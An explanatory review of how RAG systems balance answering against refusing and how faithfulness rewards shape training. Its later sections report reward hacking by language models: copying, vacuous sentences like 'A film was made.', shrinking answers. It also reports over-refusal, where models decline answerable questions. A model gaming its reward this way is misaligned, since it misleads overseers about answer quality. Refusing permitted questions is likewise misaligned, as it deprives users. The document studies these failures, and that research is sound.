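The stricter prompt removed about 21 answers per 100 answerable questions, of which only five were right. The strictest prompt removed another 34, of which 28 were right, and improved the responses to unanswerable requests by only two points. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses c and a refusal scores 0, then moving to the stricter prompt raises the score on answerable questions when c is above about 0.3, while moving from there to the strictest prompt raises it only when c is above 4.7.

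On TriviaQA, a set of easier questions, the stricter prompt didn't reduce accuracy, which was 88.0% with the default prompt and 88.4% with the stricter one. Acceptable responses to unanswerable requests rose from 53.2% to 84.3%. The strictest prompt did worse than the stricter one on both measures, at 74.8% and 83.0%. So a developer can't use the same wording for every collection.

Peng and colleagues also combine the two results into a joint score, weighting accuracy on answerable questions at 0.7 and acceptable responses to unanswerable ones at 0.3. They stress that no weights suit every application and that users should set their own. Choosing the weights means deciding how much harm an error and a refusal each do.

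In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can distinguish a harmless flaw in the evidence from one that rules out an answer. They started from questions that leading models had answered correctly, and had language models damage the question or the passages in 176 ways. A passage might give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or no longer name its chief executive. Models were supposed to still answer the mildly damaged versions, but refuse the badly damaged ones and identify the type of flaw.

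Among the models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal score with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal that gave the wrong reason counted as a failure. With one document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but its accuracy at naming the flaw was 54.1%.

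GPT-4o also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. These were the mildly damaged versions, so it would refuse far less often in normal use. But across models, those that missed fewer refusals made more false ones, with a correlation of −0.78. This suggests that the models differed more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell the two kinds of question apart. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so a model needs a better estimate of p to reduce both.

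Such estimates were poor. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the models gave the highest level for over 73% of responses, although only 40% to 69% were correct. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet more room to reason improved its refusals by less than one point. Further training looked more promising. In OLMo-2, a family of open models, models of every size were better at refusing after training on preferences between answers than after training on example answers alone.

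### Combining evidence and confidence

Joren and colleagues found that declining whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient would also discard right answers. Many of these come from the model's memory, but insufficient passages can also help by supplying a missing link or clarifying an ambiguous question. Others are lucky guesses, as with yes-or-no questions.

How much is lost by refusing in these cases depends on the model. In a small, difficult, hand-labelled set, 52 questions had insufficient passages. GPT-4o answered 20 of them and got 12 right, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 and got five right. With c = 1, GPT-4o gained four points by answering and Gemini lost 16, given the same passages. The numbers are small, but a rule based only on the passages would treat both models alike.

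Joren and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of a wrong answer from whether another model rates the passages as sufficient and how confident the answering model is. A simple statistical model combines these two signals, and the system declines to answer when the risk is too high. The developer chooses the cut-off, so a medical service can be stricter than a creative-writing tool. This comes close to the threshold rule, since the cut-off stands in for the harm done by wrong answers and refusals. Among the questions the system answered, the method raised the share of right answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. For one combination of model and question set, it did no better than confidence alone.

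Training a small model to abstain worked less well. The researchers took 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", and trained Mistral 7B on them. Abstention fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Training on the original answers alone had eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples helped slightly, but not enough to offset the effect of the other examples.

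Neither a sufficiency check nor an instruction to abstain protects against a passage that contains a plausible wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small open models on the same questions with different passages. For a question about who sang a particular song, Setiawan created the misleading passage by replacing Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's. When the passages simply lacked the answer, models instructed to abstain answered at most 3% of the time. With one misleading passage among irrelevant ones, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted wrong answer and only 3% were right.

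A second check cut the rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers. It ran the same question through the model without passages, and abstained if the model gave a different answer with high confidence. Setiawan measures that loss as a "false abstention cost", which is how often a system abstains on questions that the same model gets right when it has good passages. The measure is useful because, unlike the plain count of false refusals in the detector test, it excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

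### Invented and incomplete answers in legal research

Commercial systems make these trade-offs too, and an overall accuracy figure can hide them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put over 200 legal queries to three research tools that used retrieval. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked proper citations for its claims.

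| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 25% | about 17% | over 60% |

The products have changed since 2024, but the comparison is still useful. Westlaw's tool was clearly more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. If a false answer harms a lawyer much more than a right one helps, Ask Practical Law AI scores higher than Westlaw's tool, even though it gave more incomplete answers. With c = 4, though, all three tools would score worse than a tool that declined every query, which would score zero.

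A false answer is a nuisance if the lawyer checks it and catches the error in a minute, but it can lead to sanctions if it reaches a court.

Declining questions only helps if the system declines the ones it would get wrong. Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers than Lexis+ AI but hallucinated about as often. Excluding incomplete answers, roughly four in five answers from Lexis+ AI were accurate, compared with fewer than three in five from Ask Practical Law AI.

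### Between answering and refusing

A system can also answer in part, or admit a gap and then offer what it has. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh et al., 2026) classified responses as answers, clean refusals or hedges, which acknowledge that evidence is missing but supply related or speculative information. It compared a plain RAG system with one that used several language-model agents, on 100 questions about Korean policy reports. The plain system refused the unanswerable questions but also about a fifth of the answerable ones. The multi-agent system tended to hedge on the unanswerable ones. Only 10 of the questions were unanswerable, so the contrast is tentative.

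Hedges vary widely in value. The dishwasher owner would benefit from a reply that explained the limescale from the manual, noted that the manual has no advice on clearing cloudy glasses, and added that vinegar often works. Each part can meet its own threshold, because the explanation has a source and trying vinegar does little harm if it fails. A reply that admitted the same gap and then recommended an untested chemical would also count as a hedge, but a worse one.

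## What happens when a model is trained to maximise faithfulness?

Developers can use a faithfulness score to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the reward is the share of sentences that the retrieved passages support, training raises the score, but the model can achieve this by copying, writing less, or writing sentences that say too little to be wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its training score without learning the behaviour the score was meant to teach.

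### Early signs in summarisation

*FEQA* (2020) introduced a way to check summaries by asking questions about them. It also observed that summaries made of copied sentences are largely faithful, and that errors become more frequent as models reword more. So a method that seemed to make summaries more faithful might only have made them copy more.

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) measured how much faithfulness a model gains from copying alone. The researchers sorted the summaries in a training set into four groups by how many of their words came from the source article, and trained one model on each group without any technique for improving faithfulness. On a set of news headlines, annotators gave the model that copied least a faithfulness score of 71.8%, and the one that copied most 89.2%. The four results form a curve, and a new method improves on copying only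 if it scores higher than the curve at the same level of copying.

The table compares four systems with the curve. The last column gives the curve's value at each system's level of copying, estimated by linear interpolation between the four control models.

| System | Words taken from the article | Faithfulness | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
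| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Dependency arc entailment | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation removes the training examples that are hardest for a model to predict, and dependency arc entailment trains the model only on the words that a checker labels as factual. Both methods produced more faithful output than the ordinary model, but neither was more faithful than a model that copied as much from the source text.

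The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, shows that copying is not the only way to be faithful. It takes one summary from each of the four control models, keeps those that a specially trained checker accepts, and picks the one that copies least. When the researchers used human judgments to make the choice, faithfulness reached 98% with only 64% of the words taken from the article. The models could therefore already write faithful summaries in their own words, but they couldn't reliably identify which ones were faithful.

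*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) used faithfulness directly as a reward. The reward rose with an entailment model's confidence that the news article supported the summary. Training also penalised the summariser for drifting too far from its original behaviour. For a summariser with 11 billion parameters, the share of one-sentence summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%.

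The summaries also shrank from about 22 words to 18. The researchers examined 60 summaries from a version with a stronger penalty, all with verdicts that had changed during training, and found that 27 had lost a detail. One summary first reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, but a later version left out the manslaughter. The smallest model they tested, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the reference ones.

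Readers did not seem to miss the lost details, at least with the large model. Human raters judged that 78.0% of its summaries captured the important points, up from 61.6%, that 61.0% were concise, up from 35.0%, and that 56.6% were fully supported by the article, up from 27.3%. The original model often invented details, so leaving some out probably improved its summaries. This is the best evidence that a faithfulness reward can work, but the summaries were only one sentence long, and a model has many more ways to raise the score in a long answer.

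### How copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues tested faithfulness rewards on long RAG answers. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. They call the remaining sentences authored, meaning that the model wrote them. In answers from four models before any training on these rewards, the checker rejected authored sentences between 2.3 and 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the set of questions. This isn't just a bias in the checker, because in a separate collection of answers that people labelled, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

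Let s_a be the share of authored sentences that the checker accepts, s_c the share of copied sentences that it accepts, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward R, the share of all sentences that it accepts, is then

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

Because s_c is larger than s_a, the reward R rises whenever the model replaces an authored sentence with a copied one. Suppose s_a = 0.80 and s_c = 0.98. If the model copies 30% of its sentences, R = 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.854. If it copies 80%, R = 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.944, even though its authored sentences are no more reliable. To reach the same reward while still copying 30%, the model would have to cut the share of its authored sentences that lack support from 20% to about 7%, which is much harder to learn.

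The training algorithm makes this worse. Pham and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models with rewards:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, in this case eight.
2. Software computes the reward for each answer.
3. Each answer receives an advantage, A = (R − μ) / σ, where μ is the average reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
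4. The training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

In the last step, GRPO applies the same advantage to every sentence in an answer. Suppose one answer has two well-supported authored sentences and a copied one, and another has two well-supported authored sentences and an unsupported one. The first answer scores 1 and the second 2/3, so their advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO then makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two well-supported sentences less likely.

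Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would raise the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the authored ones that were supported and informative, and 58.8% of the vacuous ones (authored sentences that the question alone already supports).

### What the models learned

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. "Vacuous" is the share of the model's supported authored sentences that are vacuous. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text, so it partly measures accuracy and completeness. All figures except length are percentages.

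| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

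Under plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, 81% of them contained no authored sentence, and the model gave far fewer of the expected answers. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the model was nearly perfect.

Copying can't explain the whole rise. Before training, the checker accepted 84.7% of the sentences the model wrote itself on ASQA and 95.8% of those it copied. Answers made up entirely of copied sentences would therefore have scored about 95.8 on average, but the trained model scored 98.9. It must also have learned to choose sentences the checker was more likely to accept, which is easier in a 14-word answer.

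The KL penalty lowers the model's score when it moves away from its original behaviour. The penalty held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled.

The copy penalty subtracts points in proportion to the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set it just high enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. The checker must have scored most of those refusals as supported, because the average reward could not otherwise have reached 92.0. Across all the models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

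Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Here the better answer was the one with the higher faithfulness score, and the model again copied more. When the researchers used only pairs in which both answers copied about equally, the training examples did not favour copying, but it still rose, to 44.9%.

At least one model found an easier shortcut than copying. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with plain GRPO, reached a reward of 99.8 with only 4.6% of its words copied. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5. A developer who watched only for copying would have missed this. These are single training runs, so the exact figures could change on a repeat, but an exact match of 0.5 is too low to be ordinary variation between runs.

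### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes which sentences earn a reward and what the training compares them with. A sentence has to pass three tests:

1. **Copying.** Fewer than half of its words may belong to runs of five or more words from the passages.
2. **Vacuity.** The checker must reject the sentence when it sees only the question.
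3. **Support.** The checker must accept the sentence when it sees the passages, with a probability p above 0.5.

A sentence that fails any test gets a credit of 0. One that passes all three gets

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit is 0.26 if the checker's probability is 0.6, 0.85 if it is 0.9, and 1 if it is 1. Yes-or-no credit would give a sentence that barely passes the same credit as one with a probability of 1. When the researchers tried yes-or-no credit, the error rate of authored sentences rose on all five question sets.

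ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers, instead of comparing whole answers. If the well-supported authored sentences get full credit, the advantages for the two answers in the earlier example are as follows.

| Sentence | Plain GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: two supported authored sentences | +1 each | +0.71 each |
| Answer 1: copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
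| Answer 2: two supported authored sentences | −1 each | +0.71 each |
| Answer 2: unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

Pham and colleagues prove that a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that this advantage is negative whenever any sentence earns credit. Training therefore never encourages such a sentence. The proof doesn't limit how many sentences an answer contains, though, and a close paraphrase that breaks up the five-word runs still counts as authored.

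Four open models were trained with ASC on 3,689 questions and tested on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. A language model from another family judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and a checker not used in training counted the supported ones. The table gives averages over the five sets, before and after training.

| Model | Unsupported share of authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Refusals |
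|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate fell by a median of 38%, and supported authored sentences rose by a median of 46%. Three other methods also reduced the error rate, by medians of 31% to 36%. But in 55 of their 60 results, the model copied more, wrote more vacuous sentences, refused more or wrote much shorter answers. One of the three methods scored each sentence separately but left out the tests for copying and vacuity. The resulting model copied more than the original in every setting, so scoring sentences separately isn't enough to prevent copying. Removing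 only the vacuity test from ASC raised Qwen3.5-9B's error rate on specialists' questions from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The 46% makes the benefit to readers look larger than it is. ASC also reduces copying, so some of the new authored sentences only reword material the model would otherwise have copied. On the three question sets with reference answers, ASC raised the share of key points covered slightly, from 45.0% to 46.8%, while the copy penalty cut it to 31.4%.

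Human annotators confirmed that errors fell, but by less than the automatic judge had found. For each of 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they compared one random authored sentence from the original model with one from the ASC version. They found 33.2% of the original sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the new ones. That is a relative fall of about a quarter, compared with the automatic judge's 38% for the same model and question set.

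The annotators also compared whole answers without knowing which method had written them. They preferred ASC's answer to the original model's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, with the rest tied, a gap that could easily be chance. They preferred ASC's answers to those from GRPO with a KL penalty by 28 to 14, which is less likely to be chance. Two language-model judges, used on thousands of pairs, rated ASC's answers about as good as the original model's. ASC therefore seems to improve faithfulness without making answers worse, but there is no good evidence that readers find its answers better than the original model's.

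ASC makes models refuse less often, even when they should refuse. A refusal earns no credit, however appropriate it is, so a model always does better by attempting an answer. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in tests that give no points for "I don't know". The judge found that the passages lacked the answer to 85.4% of the questions that the original models declined. ASC's models answered most of those, and the judge usually preferred the refusal, giving ASC a win rate of only 32.3%. A system that has to say when the passages lack an answer would need a separate reward for doing so.

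The method has so far been tried only on models of up to nine billion parameters. It also depends on its checker.

### The case for copying

Other researchers train models to copy on purpose. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should quote its sources instead of reinterpreting them, especially in medicine. A clinician who consults a system about a rare disease may not know enough to notice that a paraphrase has changed the meaning. Copied text avoids that risk and is easy to check. Long, Wu and colleagues also found that, in a collection of labelled RAG answers, the models that copied more had fewer hallucinations.

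They wrote three kinds of prompt to produce copied answers. The strictest has a model select relevant sentences from the passages and put them in order, without adding anything. The second allows short linking sentences. The third has one model write an answer and another review it, until the answer contains enough copied text and still addresses the question. They then used DPO to teach smaller models to prefer such answers, starting from only 365 questions and their passages.

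Training made the models much better at using their passages. On FaithEval, a set of science questions with deliberately altered passages, the trained Llama-3.1-8B chose the passage's answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best competing method. As with FaithfulRAG, a high score on altered passages shows only that a model follows its passage. Accuracy on questions with unaltered passages is better evidence of usefulness, and it rose from an average of 90.3% to 95.7% across three models.

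The training used correct answers as well as copying. When a question had a known answer, the researchers added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's. It also fell when they left out the copied responses, so both parts seem to matter.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Long and colleagues selected responses for relevance and fluency as well as copying, whereas a plain faithfulness reward credits any supported sentence, relevant or not. Their comparison on FaithEval shows why selection matters. A rival method copied about 99% of its text from the passages, but its responses contained the expected answer only 17.9% of the time. Their model copied about 84%, and its responses contained the expected answer 37.2% of the time.

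Pham and colleagues concede that plain faithfulness rewards already suit applications that want verbatim quotation. That seems too generous, given that plain GRPO cut Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 14 words and lowered its exact-match score by 18 points. A good quoting system has to find the sentence that answers the question, and a faithfulness reward doesn't measure whether it does.

Copying makes sense when the exact words matter and a passage contains the whole answer. Paraphrasing a contract clause, a statute, a dosage instruction or an error message in a manual can lose something important. Copying is less suitable when an answer has to combine several passages or draw a conclusion from them. Long and colleagues found this limit in a set of medical research questions. Their training method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6% on questions where experts had readily agreed on what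 the evidence showed, but accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%, where the experts had first disagreed. They also acknowledge that a copying model will repeat errors in its sources and may answer poorly when the passages are incomplete.

### Rewards for true claims

Similar problems arise when the reward measures accuracy instead of faithfulness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from memory, and checked its claims against web search results. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, the full reward is

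R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original's.

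| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

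The model trained on precision alone made more supported claims on average than before, although Chen and colleagues warn that precision rewards teach models to write less. The model's answers still became less useful, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. When asked about Leon Wildes in an early experiment, the model described him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

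Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both but made the answers worse. The obvious remedy for thin answers thus encouraged the model to add true but irrelevant material. Adding the preference term to the precision reward brought the win rate back above 50% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. But Chen and colleagues did not have people judge the answers, so the evidence for this recovery is that one language model's judgements agreed with another's preferences.

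### Agents trained only on the final answer

Developers also do the opposite and reward a correct final answer without checking whether the model used its sources faithfully. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) notes that most existing work uses such rewards because they are simple and easy to scale. They are common in training search agents, which decide what to look up and can search several times before answering. Search-R1, the model that almost never abstained when its search tool found nothing, is a search agent trained this way.

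Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined the steps that such agents take between the question and the answer. They measured faithfulness at three points:

- whether each search follows from the reasoning just before it;
- whether the reasoning after a search uses what the search returned, without ignoring or contradicting it;
- whether the reasoning just before the final answer supports that answer.

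The main version of Search-R1 got its lowest scores on the second measure. On questions that combine facts from several articles, a language-model judge found Search-R1's reasoning faithful to the retrieved text only 56.4% of the time. The best agent tested on these questions reached 58.6%.

Accuracy did not reveal these differences. The table compares three agents on Natural Questions.

| Agent | Correct answers | Reasoning faithful to the search results |
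|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 68.5% |
| Search-R1, second version | 48.8% | 24.1% |
| DeSA-7B | 46.8% | 25.5% |

The two versions of Search-R1 were almost equally accurate, but one was nearly three times as faithful to what it had retrieved. A reward based only on the answer would be almost the same for both. The difference matters to users who need to check an answer, because reasoning that ignores the search results doesn't show where the answer came from. It could have come from the model's memory, but a low faithfulness score doesn't prove that, since a model may use a passage without showing it in its written reasoning.

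One solution is to reward both the answer and the steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* proposes

R = R_answer + (1/N) · Σ R_factuality(z_j)

where z_j is the j-th of N reasoning steps. Zhou and colleagues add rewards based on their own faithfulness measures to the reward for a correct answer. Compared with a similar version of Search-R1, their agent's reasoning was about 14% more faithful to the search results, and its answers were about 7.7% more faithful to its reasoning. Accuracy did not suffer and may have improved slightly.

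This is a much better outcome than plain faithfulness rewards produced in long answers. A likely reason is that the agent is also rewarded for a correct answer, and it misses that reward if it takes the worst shortcuts, such as declining to answer or writing an empty sentence. This safeguard requires questions with short, known answers. Someone who asks why their glasses come out cloudy needs an explanation, which can't be checked against a single string of words.

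## Why does optimising what is measured cost what is not?

Particular rewards produced copied text, shrinking answers and empty sentences, but these problems have a general cause. People value an answer for many attributes, such as whether its sources support it and whether it is true, complete, relevant and clear. A score measures only some of these. If the value of an answer is V(a₁, …, a_L), where each a is one attribute, the score is M(a₁, …, a_J), with J smaller than L.

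Two options that differ only in the dropped attributes therefore get the same score. For example, two replies about returning a lamp can both score 1.00 for faithfulness, even if one gives the steps in order and the other jumbles them.

Attributes also compete for space, time and effort. In a 40-word reply, advice on what to do next takes up space that could go to a sentence copied from the returns policy. If the copied sentence is more likely to pass the checker, a developer who optimises for the score will drop the advice.

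An incomplete score can rise harmlessly as long as the attributes it omits rise with it. Loss in those attributes depends on scarce resources and continued optimisation.

### Indicators under pressure

The social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart described this problem independently, Campbell first, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

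*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's original remark, written in 1975 about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control events. This can happen even if nobody cheats.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call an adage in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. This wording is stronger than Campbell's or Goodhart's original, since both described tendencies.

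*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) collects cases from working life. One insurance company tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by tracking returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little, but usually kept quiet when they received too much. The company also tracked how many claims its staff paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to doctors to clear up doubts. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

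The company had counted only one of the two possible errors. A faithfulness score similarly counts unsupported claims but not omissions.

The same company gave a 5% pay rise to its best workers and 4% to above-average ones, who were nearly everyone else. Anyone with three absences or late arrivals in six months lost the whole rise. Excellent work was therefore worth one extra percentage point, while attendance was worth four or five. Kerr writes that the company hoped for performance but got attendance.

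Kerr blames such failures partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and on their attention to the most visible parts of a job. Universities reward publications more than teaching, for example, because publications are easier to document. But some organisations get the behaviour they want and only claim to want something else, so poor measurement doesn't explain every case.

The cases are persuasive illustrations but weaker evidence of cause. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists received $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 cases that began and ended in 1993, 570 resulted in a finding of incapacity. Kerr attributes this to the pay, but most people who reach such a hearing may really be incapacitated, and Kerr does not compare Broward with a county that paid the same for both findings.

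Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why measuring and rewarding the desired behaviour may not be enough to produce it when part of a job is hard to measure. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises much of the accounting literature after Kerr for treating measurement and pay as enough.

### Why weak incentives can be best

Economists had long been puzzled that so many employers pay a fixed wage, even where they can measure output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The usual explanation was that workers dislike risky pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered another explanation, that most jobs contain several tasks and a bonus affects how workers divide their attention among them.

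Their main illustration is a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop unmeasured work, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, to teach the basic skills tested. Both effects are possible, but a model with only one task can't represent the second.

In the model, a worker divides effort between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured one, t₂. The wage is

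w = α · x + β

where x is measured performance, which depends on t₂ and some random error, α is the rate of incentive pay, and β is a fixed sum. The worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. People also take some satisfaction in their work, so they will put in a certain amount of effort, t̄, without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail or quality of advice. They assume a job without any of this unmeasured care is worth nothing.

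1. With a fixed wage (α = 0), the builder puts in t̄ and doesn't mind how to divide it. The homeowner can ask for some care and some speed, and gets both.
2. With a bonus for speed (α > 0), an hour spent on speed earns extra money. An hour spent on care is just as tiring and earns nothing extra, so the builder puts all the effort into speed and the job becomes worthless.
3. With a penalty for speed (α < 0), the builder stops working on speed, and the homeowner again does worse than with a fixed wage.

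The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Consistent with this, contracts for home renovation rarely include bonuses for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check its quality. Another plausible explanation, they acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design during the work, which voids any agreed deadline.

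The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other. Their more general formula allows for partial shifts of effort. If the measurement is exact, or the worker doesn't mind risk, and the worker still does some of both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

α = B_m − d · B_u

where B_m is the value of one more hour on the measured task, B_u is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours that leave the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one.

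Suppose an hour on the measured task is worth $10 to the employer (B_m) and an hour on the unmeasured task is worth $8 (B_u). If the tasks don't affect each other, d is 0 and the best bonus rate is the full $10 an hour. If each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other, d is 0.5 and the best rate is $6. If it takes a whole hour, d is 1 and the best rate is $2. If d is still 1 but the unmeasured hour is worth $12, the formula gives −$2, and the employer would do better to offer no bonus.

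The last result holds even when the employer can measure the first task perfectly. So making a faithfulness checker more accurate doesn't by itself remove the reason to neglect completeness or clarity, because the reward still gives no credit for either.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to evidence from fast-food franchising. Chains such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of the restaurant, because it belongs to someone else. A franchisee owns that value and has a reason to protect it. The pattern fits the theory, but other differences between managers and franchisees might also explain it.

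The comparison with workers is only partial, because a language model doesn't get tired or take satisfaction in its work. A worker's limited hours correspond roughly to the limited number of sentences in an answer, and a fixed wage to leaving the model as it was before it was rewarded for faithfulness. The model may have answered poorly then, but its answers included at least some synthesis and explanation that a faithfulness reward does nothing to preserve.

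### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a measure can fail. In their basic setup, someone wants a high value of a goal G but can see only a metric M, so they accept every option whose M exceeds a threshold.

- Regressional: choosing options with a high score also chooses options whose measurement errors happen to be in their favour.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds.
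- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the score and, in doing so, breaks the link that connected it to the goal.
- Adversarial: other people or systems, with aims of their own, exploit the score or change what it measures.

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best. In the simplest case, M = G + error, where G and the error are independent and normally distributed. If G and the error have equal variance, then on average only half of an option's advantage in M is an advantage in G. When Gao and colleagues chose answers by automatic citation recall, human-judged recall rose by just over half as much as automatic recall, a loss of about the same size.

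Extremal failures are harder to predict from ordinary data. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds above their design limit, so the relationship between the reading and the damage changes where it matters most. The model that learned to write "A film was made." is a similar case. In ordinary answers, a supported sentence usually tells the reader something, but this stops being true when nearly every sentence is written to pass the checker.

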